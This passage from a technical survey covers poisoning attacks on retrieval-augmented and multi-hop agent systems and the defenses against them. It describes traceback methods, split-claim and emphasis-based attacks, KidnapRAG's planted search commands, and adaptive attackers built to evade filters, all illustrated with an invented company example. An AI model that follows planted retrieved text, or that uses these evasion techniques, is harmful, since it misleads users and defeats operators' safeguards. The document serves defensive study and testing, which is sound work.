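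The operator therefore needs to rule out ordinary model errors first. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error is treated as the model's own. In their tests with unpoisoned collections, this correctly identified 97 percent of such errors. But the test may miss the many multi-hop errors that come from missing evidence. An attacker could also choose a false founder whom the model already tends to name, and the operator would then wrongly clear the planted page.

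### The test in which planted texts work only together

The RAGOrigin paper includes what it calls a multihop attack, in which the wrong answer appears only when the model reads several planted texts together. In its example, one text names Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in 2024 and Sam Altman in 2026, and gives the current year as 2024. The model still answers correctly when it reads only this text. It gives the wrong name when it also reads a second text with an instruction to answer only for 2026.

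This is a demanding test because RAGOrigin scores each text separately, and neither text causes the error by itself. It still performed well:

| Dataset | Planted texts missed | Genuine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 1% |
| MS-MARCO | 2% | 4% |
| BoolQ | 1% | 4% |
| SQuAD | 0% | 2% |

These results are good evidence that RAGOrigin can handle planted texts that depend on each other. It probably succeeded because each planted text began with the target question, which would give the text high scores on two of the three signals regardless of its effect on the answer.

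Those signals would probably be weaker in a corrupted chain of searches. The page naming Vey only has to rank highly for "Who founded Halden Optics?", so the attacker doesn't need to copy a question about a river into it. The model in the test read both texts in one prompt, whereas in the Halden case the first false fact determines what the system searches for next. The texts that together caused the error in the test were also all planted, but the Halden error depends on one planted page and two genuine ones, so a method that flagged every page necessary for the error would be wrong about two of the three.

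The test therefore covers the case of pages A and B at a single hop, but not the Halden chain.

### RAGCharacter: finding the words inside a passage

If an attacker inserts one sentence into a long, genuine page, deleting the page would also delete its true content. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, tries to find the words that caused the wrong answer by rerunning the model on the logged prompt with parts of it masked.

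1. It finds the highest-ranked passage containing the wrong answer, masks that answer and replays. If the error disappears, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it masks up to five passages in turn, preferring those that contain the wrong answer, and selects the one whose removal weakens the error most.
3. Within that passage, it tests up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It shortens the best candidate in up to six steps.
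5. If the error remains, it masks what it has found and repeats the process, for at most three rounds.

One replay is often enough. If each shortening step takes one replay, the limits allow about 30 replays per round and 90 in total.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with six models. They measured how well the marked characters matched the planted claim, using an F1 score that is 1 for a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Depending on the test, 0 to 23 percent of the marked characters lay outside the planted claim.

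These scores cover only cases where the wrong answer matched a claim in a retrieved passage. They also rate the span the method picks by first searching for the exact wrong answer, not the span it finds by masking and replaying. The scores may therefore partly reflect how easily a text search finds a planted answer that appears word for word.

RAGCharacter would probably fail at its first step if applied to the full Halden question. It would find "Senn" on the accurate river page, mask it, and stop because the answer disappeared. At hop 1, where the wrong answer is "Karl Vey", the same shortcut would lead to a page that names him. If that page is the planted one, masking his name would test the right claim.

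### Token-influence tracing: a warning before the answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proposes TRACE, which looks for influential words that recur across several passages. TRACE doesn't need a reported error and can run before the system answers, but it requires access to the model's gradients, which hosted models usually don't provide.

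For each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, TRACE measures how strongly a small change to the token's vector xᵢ would affect the probability of a fixed phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:". The influence is

‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂.

1. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases.
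2. It keeps phrases that recur in a minimum number of passages.
3. It repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase in place of y and takes the three most influential tokens in each passage.
4. It raises an alarm if any of these tokens recurs in enough passages.

In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks and falsely flagged 13 percent of clean questions, averaged over three models and three datasets. It also found at least part of the attacker's answer in 81 percent of attacks. With a more sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95 to 100 percent of attacks and took about one second per question on two models and nine seconds on the third. RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 percent and took about 5 to 17 seconds per question on the same models.

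This method can flag genuine agreement between passages as an attack. On 17 clean sets that Chen and colleagues assembled, each with at least three passages supporting the right answer, the false positive rate rose to 39 percent. Three legitimate pages naming Mira Toll could therefore trigger an alarm, while a single page naming Vey would not, because his name would not recur.

An alarm applies to the whole retrieved set and doesn't identify a responsible passage. If 100 of 10,000 questions were attacked, the balanced setting would produce about 88 true alarms and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen for this reason.

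### Applying the methods to a chain of searches

RAGOrigin is the only method with a reported test on iterative retrieval. Zhang and colleagues applied it to IRCoT, a system that alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching again. Across the nine attacks, RAGOrigin missed almost no planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4 percent of genuine ones. But the test used Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly single-hop, and the planted texts targeted the final answer. The test shows that extra searches alone don't defeat RAGOrigin, but not that it can trace a planted bridge fact.

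| Method | What it identifies | Errors in the main tests | Cost per question | Reported iterative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Passages | Misses up to 3.2% of planted texts, flags up to 2.7% of genuine ones | One model call per text judged | None |
| RAGOrigin | Passages | Misses up to 1%, flags up to 3% | 1.3 to 2.2 seconds | IRCoT, on mostly single-hop questions |
| RAGCharacter | Words within a passage | 0 to 23% of marked characters are wrong | One to about 90 replays | None |
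| TRACE | A suspicious set and its likely target | Misses 12% of attacks, flags 13% of clean questions | About 1 to 9 seconds | None |

A defender can make the problem more like the published tests by tracing a single hop. The defender gives RAGForensics "Who founded Halden Optics?" and "Karl Vey" instead of the river question and "the Senn". The planted page then directly supports the reported wrong answer, and the river page is irrelevant. RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter can use the same pair. This approach is untested on corrupted chains, and the published tests usually used five planted texts per question instead of one. It also works only if the log records the sub-question and the accepted name, and someone has checked that the name is false.

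### After finding the passage

The operator should first move the suspect page out of the searchable collection and keep a copy as evidence and in case the suspicion is wrong. If the attacker altered a genuine page, restoring its previous version preserves the true content. Any summaries, graph entries and stored notes derived from the page need the same treatment, because they may still contain the claim after the page is gone.

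Rerunning the Halden question from hop 1 should then lead to Toll, Arnsby and the Lode. If the system still returns Vey, it is probably using another planted page, or the claim remains somewhere in the index. If it finds no founder, the collection may lack a good page about Toll. For errors not caused by planted text, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a correct text that ranks highly for the question, which could also fill this gap.

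Other users may have received wrong answers from the same page. The operator can search the log for runs in which the page reached the model, and for runs in which the system accepted Vey as the founder. The second search is more useful for corrections because it includes answers based on other copies of the claim. The operator should rerun the questions from the second search and notify the users whose answers change.

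Planted pages that no one has retrieved yet don't appear in the log. To find them, the operator can search the collection for several wordings of the false claim and check other pages from the same account or source root.

Automatic deletion would gradually damage the collection, even with a low error rate. RAGForensics examines at least five genuine texts in a typical trace. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of them, 100 traces will remove about ten genuine texts. Losing the page about Brackwell's river would prevent correct answers about that town and leave the false claim about the founder in place.

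An attacker can exploit the same process by reporting a correct answer as wrong. The RAGOrigin paper acknowledges this false-flag attack and recommends that a person verify reports. RAGForensics is especially vulnerable because it tells its judging model to ignore whether the answer is true. If someone reports "Mira Toll" as the wrong founder, RAGForensics will probably flag the genuine pages that name her, and deleting them would leave Vey as the only candidate.

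A person should therefore confirm that the bridge fact is false before the operator removes a page indefinitely, and the operator should be able to restore it. A false fact doesn't prove an attack, because the page may be out of date or contain an honest mistake. Its owner should have a chance to correct it before the operator blocks the source.

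## Testing the defenses against an attacker who knows them

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to get past a particular defense. An attacker who learns that a system looks for dead ends, or for passages that resemble each other, can write pages that pass the check. To find out how much protection would remain, a defender has to attack the system with the same knowledge and measure the results without overstating how well the defense works.

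### Setting up the test

A test of a planted bridge fact can follow these steps:

1. Run the undefended system on the clean collection. Keep the questions it answers correctly by way of the intended bridge facts.
2. Confirm that it needs each hop. For the Halden question, remove every page that names Mira Toll as the founder and ask again. If the answer is still the Lode, drop the question.
3. Choose a hop and plant a false fact there, leaving the true page in place. Genuine pages should supply the later facts about the false entity, as they do for Karl Vey.
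4. Run the system with and without the defense, on both the clean and the poisoned collection. Log whether the planted page reached the model.
5. Sort every run into one of five outcomes: the right answer, the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, an abstention or no answer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with pages designed to pass the defense.

Zhou and colleagues apply the first step strictly, counting a question only if the agent follows the intended route and answers correctly when not under attack. This check provides weaker evidence than the removal test in step 2, because a model that already knows the answer may still search for each entity in turn.

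The log in step 4 helps to explain a low attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues added genuine passages to HotpotQA to make two enlarged collections. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 81 percent to 20 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second, but the planted texts also reached the model less often. The F1 score for retrieving them fell from 1.00 to 0.50 and then 0.18. The low success rates therefore partly reflect competition from the added passages, and they don't show that the model resists planted text it has read. One version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 47 percent of the time on the first enlarged collection and 12 percent on the second.

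### Questions the model has memorized

Suppose a model can answer 30 of 100 test questions from memory whatever the collection contains, and an attack misleads it on 80 percent of the rest. The measured success rate across all 100 questions is 56 percent. On questions about private files, which the model can't answer from memory, the same attack would succeed 80 percent of the time.

In *One Shot Dominance* (2025), GPT-3.5 correctly answered 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions without retrieval, which suggests how common questions a model can answer from memory are. On those 118 questions, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9 percent of the time when half of the supplied documents were false, and 2.5 percent of the time when a quarter were. Memory probably helped keep these rates low, but how much it helped is unknown without a matching test on questions the models had not memorized.

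Fictional cases, like the invented archive items in the Socrates-RAG test, avoid the problem. The same person or model should write both the genuine and the planted pages, so that their style doesn't reveal which ones are planted. Closed-book checks need a separate test on real facts, since no model can recall the founder of an invented company.

New questions about real facts are a compromise, because a model can't have memorized the questions but may know some of the facts. Zhou and colleagues took 6,002 chains of linked facts from Wikidata and kept 397 in which a Wikipedia page showed the fact needed at each hop. From these they built 524 three-hop questions that name neither the intermediate entities nor the answer. They kept a question only if at least two of three models found the intended route and the right answer. An operator can get closer to real conditions by writing questions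 from internal documents that are newer than the model's training data.

### One denominator for every result

The defender should divide every outcome by the same number, the number of attacked questions. Suppose two defenses each face 200 attacks that would mislead the undefended system:

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Flagged questions corrected | 80 | 112 |
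| Recovery as a share of flagged questions | 80% | 70% |
| Recovery as a share of all attacked questions | 40% | 56% |

Counting only flagged questions makes Defense A look better because it excludes the 100 attacks the defense failed to flag. HoG-GRAG's published recovery rates appear to have this flaw.

Testing only on questions where the attack has already succeeded also makes a defense look more effective than it is. Suppose the attacked system names Vey in 70 percent of runs, and the question is included because the attack succeeded in one run. Rerunning the system with no defense would then "recover" the right founder 30 percent of the time. A second undefended run on the same questions measures this effect.

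If the test includes only clean questions that the undefended system got right, a defense can lower clean accuracy but can't raise it. The defender should therefore also measure clean accuracy on a random sample of ordinary questions.

Small tests need a margin of error, even when no attack succeeds. Cordon-MAS endorsed the planted claim in none of 49 HotpotQA queries, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

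### Choosing the attack

Each kind of defense relies on an assumption, and the most informative attack is one that breaks it.

| Defense | Assumption | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check between hops | A false bridge fact leads to a dead end or a visible conflict | One page that supplies the whole false chain |
| Check on each passage separately | A harmful page looks suspicious by itself | A falsehood split between several pages |
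| Check on the final answer | The damage shows in the answer | Pages that redirect the agent's searches |
| Fact-checking | At least one claim is false | True facts with misleading emphasis |
| Vote over repeated runs | The runs make different mistakes | Any page that misleads every run in the same way |

An attacker who knows the defenses can use false updates against closed-book checks and reworded copies against source counting. A defense that does well against one attack may fail against another. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defenses against 13 attacks and found that methods for detecting planted text had little effect on most of the attacks. Hybrid methods, which combine detection with changes to the prompt or system, did best but gave only partial protection.

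### A complete false chain in one page

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, plants a single document that connects all the entities in the question and leads to a wrong answer. The attack also gives the document a recent date and a claim of institutional backing. For the Halden question, the document would name Vey as the founder and give a birthplace and a river.

A consistency check could catch the false chain only at hop 1, where the two founders conflict, as with the complete false chains that Liang and colleagues planted in a graph. A rule requiring a second source root would also stop the chain, because all of it has the same root. *One Shot Dominance* tested neither defense.

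The paper tested Astute RAG and InstructRAG, the second of which has the model choose an answer based on reasons it finds in the documents. Each system searched once per question. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's results for six models on 100 HotpotQA questions. An attack succeeds if the attacker's answer appears in the output.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
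|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not listed | Not listed | 87.0% |
| InstructRAG | 80.3% | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| Astute RAG | 77.2% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

Both defenses roughly halved the attack's success, but accuracy stayed 24 to 29 points below its clean level.

The claims of authority were particularly effective. Adding them to the false documents raised the attack's average success across three GPT models from 9 to 45 percent on the 118 memorized questions, when three-quarters of the supplied documents were correct. This is another reason to judge a page's authority by its recorded source roots.

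A defender can use the same structure. When half of the documents were false, rewriting the genuine ones as complete chains of evidence raised average accuracy from 79.6 to 88.1 percent. A genuine page that gave Toll, Arnsby and the Lode together would probably be harder to displace than three separate pages.

### A falsehood split between harmless pages

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) splits a false claim between two pages. In the Halden case, one page could say that Karl Vey founded a lens workshop, and another that the workshop later became Halden Optics. A model that reads both will conclude that Vey founded Halden Optics, although neither page says so.

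The tests placed two planted pages among ten retrieved ones and used Gemini-2.0-Flash to write the answers. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared on HotpotQA, with results for PoisonedRAG's direct false claims for comparison.

| Filter | Direct claim | Split claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| AVFilter | 49.0% | 75.3% |
| RAGForensics | 13.4% | 51.0% |
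| RAGDefender | 13.0% | 24.4% |
| FilterRAG | 11.6% | 15.3% |

RAGForensics weakened the most, as expected of a method that judges each text separately. ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions between pages, and the two planted pages had none. RAGDefender and FilterRAG, which looks for unusually dense keywords, still blocked most attacks. FilterRAG did worse on Natural Questions, where the split claim succeeded 40.6 percent of the time.

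These results came partly from splitting the claim and partly from added phrases that push the model to rely on the pages. The attacker tunes these phrases by querying the target system. Without the phrases and with no filter, the split claim succeeded 66.0 percent of the time on HotpotQA, less often than the direct claim.

The paper also reports a bypass rate, the share of originally successful attacks that still succeed with a filter in place. On Natural Questions, 88.0 percent of attacks succeeded without a filter, and AVFilter's bypass rate was 90.4 percent. Together, these figures imply that at least 79.6 percent of all attacks succeeded with the filter, but the paper reports 72.3 percent. The figures may come from separate runs. Raw counts for one fixed set of questions would make such a discrepancy easier to resolve.

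Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose HODOR, a defense that, like RobustRAG, isolates documents and takes a majority vote. It reduced attack success but markedly lowered clean accuracy on HotpotQA. Isolating passages within each hop might avoid most of that loss. Neither planted page would produce a vote for Vey, because neither alone answers "Who founded Halden Optics?" But a true founder who could be identified only by combining two pages would get no votes either.

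Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, split a claim across five pages and tested 108 system configurations. The attack grew stronger when the system retrieved more passages or when the attacker had poisoned more than one database. Defenses that retrieve extra passages to outvote a planted one may also collect more pieces of a split claim, so a test should vary the number of passages retrieved.

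The defender should also test the model that will be deployed, because a smaller substitute could make the system look safer than it is. The split claim succeeded 88.0 percent of the time against Gemini-2.0-Flash on Natural Questions, but only 46.0 percent against the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two pages.

### Redirecting an agent one search at a time

The passages in KidnapRAG lead an agent away from the user's question through a series of suggested searches, and the last page tells it what to answer. KidnapRAG therefore partly tests whether an agent resists planted commands. Choi and colleagues applied RAGDefender and two prompt-based defenses, Sandwich and Spotlighting, each at every step. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, and Spotlighting marks that text as data.

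Each cell below gives the percentage of HotpotQA runs in which the attacker's answer appeared, followed by the percentage in which the right answer appeared.

| Model | Right answers, no attack | No defense | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 39 / 20 | 28 / 27 | 28 / 24 | 47 / 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 64 / 20 | 66 / 16 | 22 / 11 | 40 / 41 |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 51 / 35 | 18 / 57 | 17 / 57 | 10 / 67 |
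| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68 | 23 / 46 | 14 / 43 | 20 / 46 | 4 / 54 |

RAGDefender nearly restored clean accuracy with QwQ, but the attacker's answer became more common with Qwen2.5. With Llama, spotlighting cut the attacker's answers from 64 to 22 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 20 to 11 percent.

Checking the final answer for the attacker's message can miss the damage. When Choi and colleagues left out the last page, the message never appeared, but Qwen2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68 to 24 percent because the agent had used its searches on the wrong subject.

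Checking each query against the question and the facts the agent has accepted would catch more of this. In one run, an agent with a question about two orchids began searching for a quotation by an invented person with no connection to the question or those facts. This check would not catch Vey, because he enters the next query as the accepted answer to the first sub-question. Choi and colleagues list consistency checks across steps and estimates of source credibility as defenses they did not test.

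Hiding the agent's reasoning and queries from the attacker lowered the attack's success on HotpotQA from 51 to 38 percent with QwQ but left it at 23 percent with DeepSeek. An operator has little reason to display these details to anonymous users, but hiding them is not enough protection.

### Salience Induction: misleading with true facts

Zhou and colleagues designed Salience Induction, an attack that keeps every statement true. The attacker edits a genuine page by changing the order of its sentences, their formatting and how certain they sound, or by adding true sentences that associate a rival entity with the question's subject.

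Suppose a genuine page says that Mira Toll founded Halden Optics and that Karl Vey ran it for its first ten years. An editor could open the page with Vey's role in building the company and mention Toll only in a hedged sentence near the end. An agent trying to find the founder's birthplace might then search for Vey's, although the page never calls him the founder.

The main test used GPT-5.1 as the agent and 144 three-hop questions about finance and medicine, all of which it had answered correctly by the intended route. An automated editor had six attempts per question and could change up to 30 percent of the text, but changed 8.4 percent on average.

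An attack counted as successful if the agent read an edited page and then searched for any entity outside the correct chain, even if its final answer was correct.

| Result | Runs out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a wrong entity | 120 | 83.3% |
| Searched for the attacker's chosen entity | 75 | 52.1% |
| Gave a wrong final answer | 91 | 63.2% |

The first measure shows exactly where the chain went wrong, but it overstates the harm to users. It would also penalize a careful agent that looked up both Toll and Vey before deciding between them. A defense that searches again is better judged by the bridge fact it finally accepts and the answer it gives.

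In this test, an edited page always reached the agent when the agent searched for that page's subject. With an ordinary vector retriever returning three pages, the attack's success rate fell to 75.0 percent. The same edited pages misdirected 48 to 68 percent of runs when reused unchanged on 14 other combinations of model and agent design.

Some of the questions may have had more than one defensible answer. In the paper's worked example, the agent must find the country of the stock exchange where the insurer AXA is listed. The expected answer is the United States, for the New York Stock Exchange, but the unedited page says AXA's shares trade in both New York and Paris. After the attack, the agent answers France, which the unedited page also supports. Such cases may be uncommon, since two people who checked 100 of the benchmark's questions accepted 97 percent of the expected answers and judged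 95 percent of the questions well formed. Still, the attack worked most often, 95.8 percent of the time, when the rival entity had the same kind of relationship to the subject as the correct one, compared with 68.8 percent when the relationship was more distant. Precise sub-questions, such as one that asks for the primary exchange instead of "the" exchange, should therefore help.

### Why the usual defenses miss it

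| Defense | Runs misdirected | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Fact check of each document | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Detector for planted commands | 82.6% | 100.0% |
| Marking retrieved text as data | 81.2% | 100.0% |
| Majority of three runs | 75.7% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrasing each document | 50.7% | 88.9% |
| Summarizing each document | 39.6% | 77.8% |
| Salience Normalization | 15.3% | 94.4% |
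| Salience Normalization, adaptive attacker | 23.6% | 94.4% |

The fact check failed because every document it examined was accurate, and the mistake was in the link the agent drew from the document. A defense could check that link by looking for a page that states that Vey founded Halden Optics, a sentence the attack's rules forbid adding. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking links in the middle of the chain but did not test this. Such a check would not help in the AXA case, where the page does support the link to Paris.

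Voting failed because all three runs read the same edited page, which pushed each of them toward the same entity.

Zhou and colleagues describe 75.7 percent as the result of the strongest existing defense. That description excludes paraphrasing and summarizing, which both blocked more attacks, apparently by disturbing the misleading emphasis, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 and 22 points.

### Salience Normalization and its cost

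Salience Normalization rewrites each retrieved page by fixed rules before the agent reads it. The last column shows the attack's success rate when Zhou and colleagues left out one step. The rate was 15.3 percent with the full method.

| Step | What it does | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits the page into separate sentences | 22.2% |
| 2 | Shuffles the sentences | 27.8% |
| 3 | Removes headings, bold type, lists and other formatting | 24.3% |
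| 4 | Deletes words of certainty and doubt, using a list of 40 | 18.1% |
| 5 | Weakens phrases that give an entity a leading role, using 22 patterns | 36.1% |

The fifth step matters most. For example, it would change "the primary subsidiary of" to "a subsidiary of". The whole procedure takes less than 50 milliseconds per page and doesn't call a language model.

Normalization lost 8 of the 144 clean answers. If 100 of 10,000 questions were attacked this way, it would prevent about 68 misdirected runs and lose about 550 correct answers. The loss may be smaller on ordinary questions, because GPT-5.1 had answered all 144 correctly without the defense and so could only get worse. But some of the loss comes from the normalization steps themselves. Shuffling can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and deleting "primary" removes the detail needed to answer a question about the primary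 exchange.

Normalization could also help an attacker who plants false facts. If a genuine page describes Vey as "reportedly" the founder, the fourth step turns a rumor into a statement of fact. A system that uses normalization should keep the original page for its source and fact checks, and use the normalized copy only to choose the bridge entity. No one has tested this arrangement.

### How hard the adaptive attacker should try

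Zhou and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the full normalization procedure, including its word lists and shuffling method. The attacker could apply the procedure to each edit before trying it on the agent, and it used phrases that assign a role but were not on the lists. The attacker's success rate rose from 15.3 to 23.6 percent (from 22 to 34 of 144 runs).

The increase is modest, but the 23.6 percent figure comes from a single automated editor. An attacker with more attempts or a human writer's judgment might do better, so an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the risk. The lists were also built for finance and medicine, the two subjects in the test. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each new subject takes an expert two to four hours.

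Testers should state how much effort they allowed the attacker, since that changes the result. The original attack misdirected 83.3 percent of runs with a limit of 30 percent of the text, but 47.2 percent with a limit of 10 percent. The number of queries to the target system also matters. The InceptionRAG attack can use up to 25 per question, so limits on repeated, nearly identical queries could slow an attacker down.

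A defender can start by asking a colleague to attack the defense, given its prompts, thresholds and word lists. The colleague may add three pages and gets 25 tries at each question. The defender should set aside half of the questions until the defense is final, because fixing each weakness as the colleague finds it will inflate the defense's results on the questions they both worked on.

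## Choosing a combination and counting its cost

Every defense adds time, adds model calls or loses some correct answers, and combining defenses increases all three effects. Multi-hop retrieval is slow even without a defense, so an operator should measure how long it takes undefended before deciding how much to add.

### What undefended retrieval costs

Kang and Li timed DeFT-RAG and 13 other methods on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The table compares plain RAG with the methods that search hop by hop.

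| Method | Median seconds per question | Language model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1,279 |
| IRCoT | 4.6 | 3.0 | 9,775 |
| LogicRAG | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1,926 |
| Hi-Q | 6.4 | 6.6 | 13,928 |
| Self-Ask | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6,140 |
| DeFT-RAG | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1,569 |
| DeFT-RAG with a hosted decision model | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1,699 |

A defense that adds one second would make IRCoT take about a fifth longer, and one that adds 16 seconds would make it take more than four times as long.

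DeFT-RAG took the longest, although it made fewer calls than Hi-Q or Self-Ask. It uses a small second model to decide which passages are relevant and when to stop gathering facts. That model ran on one graphics processor, handled one request at a time, and took up 60 to 70 percent of the answering time. When Kang and Li replaced it with a hosted model that took about 0.16 seconds per call, the median time fell by half and accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. A defense that calls a small verifier at every hop could cause the same delay, so an operator should time the defense on the hardware that will run it.

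DeFT-RAG can also store the answers to sub-questions and reuse them. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it took 23.1 percent of its sub-answers from this store and made 12.9 percent fewer model calls, with no loss of accuracy. A defended system could store only facts that have passed its checks, then skip the checks when the same sub-question comes up again. But if "Karl Vey" gets into the store as the founder of Halden Optics, the system will give that name in answer to every later question about the founder, without searching. The system should record which pages each stored fact came from and delete the fact when any of those pages changes.

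### What each defense adds

The next table includes *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a three-layer filter placed between the retriever and the language model. An empty cell means the value is unknown. The rows come from different models, datasets and hardware, so they show only the rough size of each cost and can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | What it assumes | Extra model calls | Added seconds | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Multi-hop test | Attack designed to evade it |
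|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoG-GRAG | The true fact is in the retrieved subgraph | 3.1 to 4.0 per question | | −1.0 to −2.3 | Two-hop questions | |
| ReliableRAG | The evaluator recognizes false facts | One per chain per hop, plus advance scoring | | | Two to four hops | |
| TrustRAG, both stages | Planted pages look alike or contradict the model's memory | | | −11.1 | HotpotQA, one search | |
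| Astute RAG | The falsehood contradicts the model's memory | | | −7 to +25 | HotpotQA | False updates: 23 to 77% succeed |
| Two source roots | Records of origin are accurate | 0 | | | None | |
| CoordGuard | Planted pages resemble each other | 0 | 0.03 | −1.3 with a threshold, −13.6 without | HotpotQA, one search | |
| RAGDefender | Planted pages resemble each other | 0 | 0.8 | Up to −2 | HotpotQA, one search and agents | Split claims: 24% succeed |
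| RobustRAG | Few planted pages per search | 10 per search of ten passages | | −11 to +2 | HotpotQA, one search | Certificate covers it, up to a set number of pages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Most pages agree | 10 per search of ten passages | | −0.6 | HotpotQA, one search | Split claims: 79% succeed |
| PRA-RAG | Most sets of three passages are clean | 0 | | −5 to −17 | HotpotQA, one search | |
| Socrates-RAG | The collection holds a deciding record | 3 per question | 25 | | Fictional two-hop cases | Not tested |
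| Cordon-MAS | Genuine pages support each other | | | −4 on average | HotpotQA | |
| Salience Normalization | The attack works through emphasis | 0 | Under 0.05 per page | −5.6 | Three-hop questions, agents | 24% of runs misdirected |
| TRIS, first two layers | Planted pages repeat the question or form a minority group | 0 | 0.01 | | HotpotQA, one search | 32 to 44% succeed |
| TRIS, all three layers | The model also knows the answer | About one per remaining passage | 16 to 19 | | HotpotQA, one search | 15% succeed on Natural Questions |

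The figures for Socrates-RAG cover its whole run, including the final answer. If another system called it to settle a doubtful hop, those figures would be added in full to that system's own.

ReliableRAG scores facts in advance, so much of its work is done before a user asks a question. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, each question came with only 10 or 20 documents. A company would have to score its whole collection once, then every new or changed page. Kang and Li's measurements of index building suggest how large such a job can be. For collections of about 6,000 to 12,000 passages, the graph-based methods that use a language model to extract facts needed 2,100 to 147,000 model calls.

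Traceback adds no waiting time, since it starts after a user has reported a wrong answer.

### How costs build up across hops

False alarms build up across hops by the same formula as the risk of corruption. If a check's errors are independent and it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean hops, it flags 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent, of clean four-hop questions. To flag only 5 percent of those questions, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1.3 percent of clean hops.

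Adding checks has the same effect as adding hops if any single check can raise a flag. The table uses invented figures for three checks, assumed to be independent, that each wrongly flag 5 percent of clean hops and catch 60 percent of planted facts.

| Rule for flagging a hop | Clean hops flagged | Clean four-hop questions flagged | Planted facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5.0% | 18.5% | 60% |
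| Any of the three checks | 14.3% | 46.0% | 94% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 2.9% | 65% |

The two-check rule does better than a single check in every column, but that depends on the checks failing independently. A page that names an obscure person with a real biography can pass both the consistency check and the closed-book check, so the real gain will be smaller. An operator can estimate the real gain by running all the checks on the same planted facts and counting how many facts pass both checks in each pair.

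A check adds its full duration to the waiting time at every hop if the next query can't start until the check finishes. Two checks that take 0.5 and 2 seconds add 2.5 seconds per hop when they run in sequence and 2 seconds when they run in parallel, though parallel calls still cost money.

A system can also start the next search while it checks the previous hop's fact. Suppose each of four hops takes 2 seconds and each check takes 1 second. Waiting for every check takes 12 seconds in total. If each check runs during the next hop, only the final check adds time, and the total is 9 seconds. When a check fails, the system has to discard the search it started early and keep those passages out of the model's notes.

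### Running the expensive check only on flagged hops

Most hops will be clean, so a system can run a cheap check on all of them and an expensive one only where the cheap check raises a flag. This is called gating. The expected time for a hop is

base + check + share flagged × repair,

where base is the time for an undefended hop, check is the time for the cheap check, and repair is the time for everything the system does after a flag.

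In an invented example, each hop takes 2 seconds and checking it adds 0.2 seconds. The check flags 5 percent of hops, and each flagged hop needs a 16-second repair. The expected time is 2 + 0.2 + 0.05 × 16 = 3 seconds per hop, or 9 seconds for three hops. Repairing all three hops without checking first would take 54 seconds.

About 86 percent of three-hop questions would raise no flag and take 6.6 seconds, and nearly all the others would take 22.6 seconds, so few users would wait the average 9 seconds. An operator with a time limit should look at the slowest answers as well as the average.

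Gating also limits how much protection the compute-heavy repair can provide. If the lightweight check flags 80 percent of planted facts and the repair corrects 90 percent of those, the system corrects 72 percent of all planted facts. Even a perfect repair could not raise this above 80 percent, because planted facts that get past the check never reach the repair.

An attacker can also plant contradictions just to slow the system down. If the system flagged half of the hops in the example, the expected time per hop would rise from 3 to 10.2 seconds. A limit on repairs per question would contain this delay, with the system abstaining once it reaches the limit.

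### TRIS: what an expensive layer adds

TRIS can run with or without gating. Its first layer converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a different model from the retriever's, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. Its second layer removes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. Its third layer compares the passages with the model's closed-book answer, which it gives without retrieval, and removes those that strongly contradict that answer and show no sign of a genuine update. If that answer is uncertain, the layer keeps the passage.

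Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew TRIS's design but not its settings, and reworded the question before pasting it into the planted pages. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against the first two layers and 15 percent against all three. The third layer also raised accuracy under attack from 43 to 61 percent, but it added 16 to 19 seconds to each query, which took about 0.35 seconds without it.

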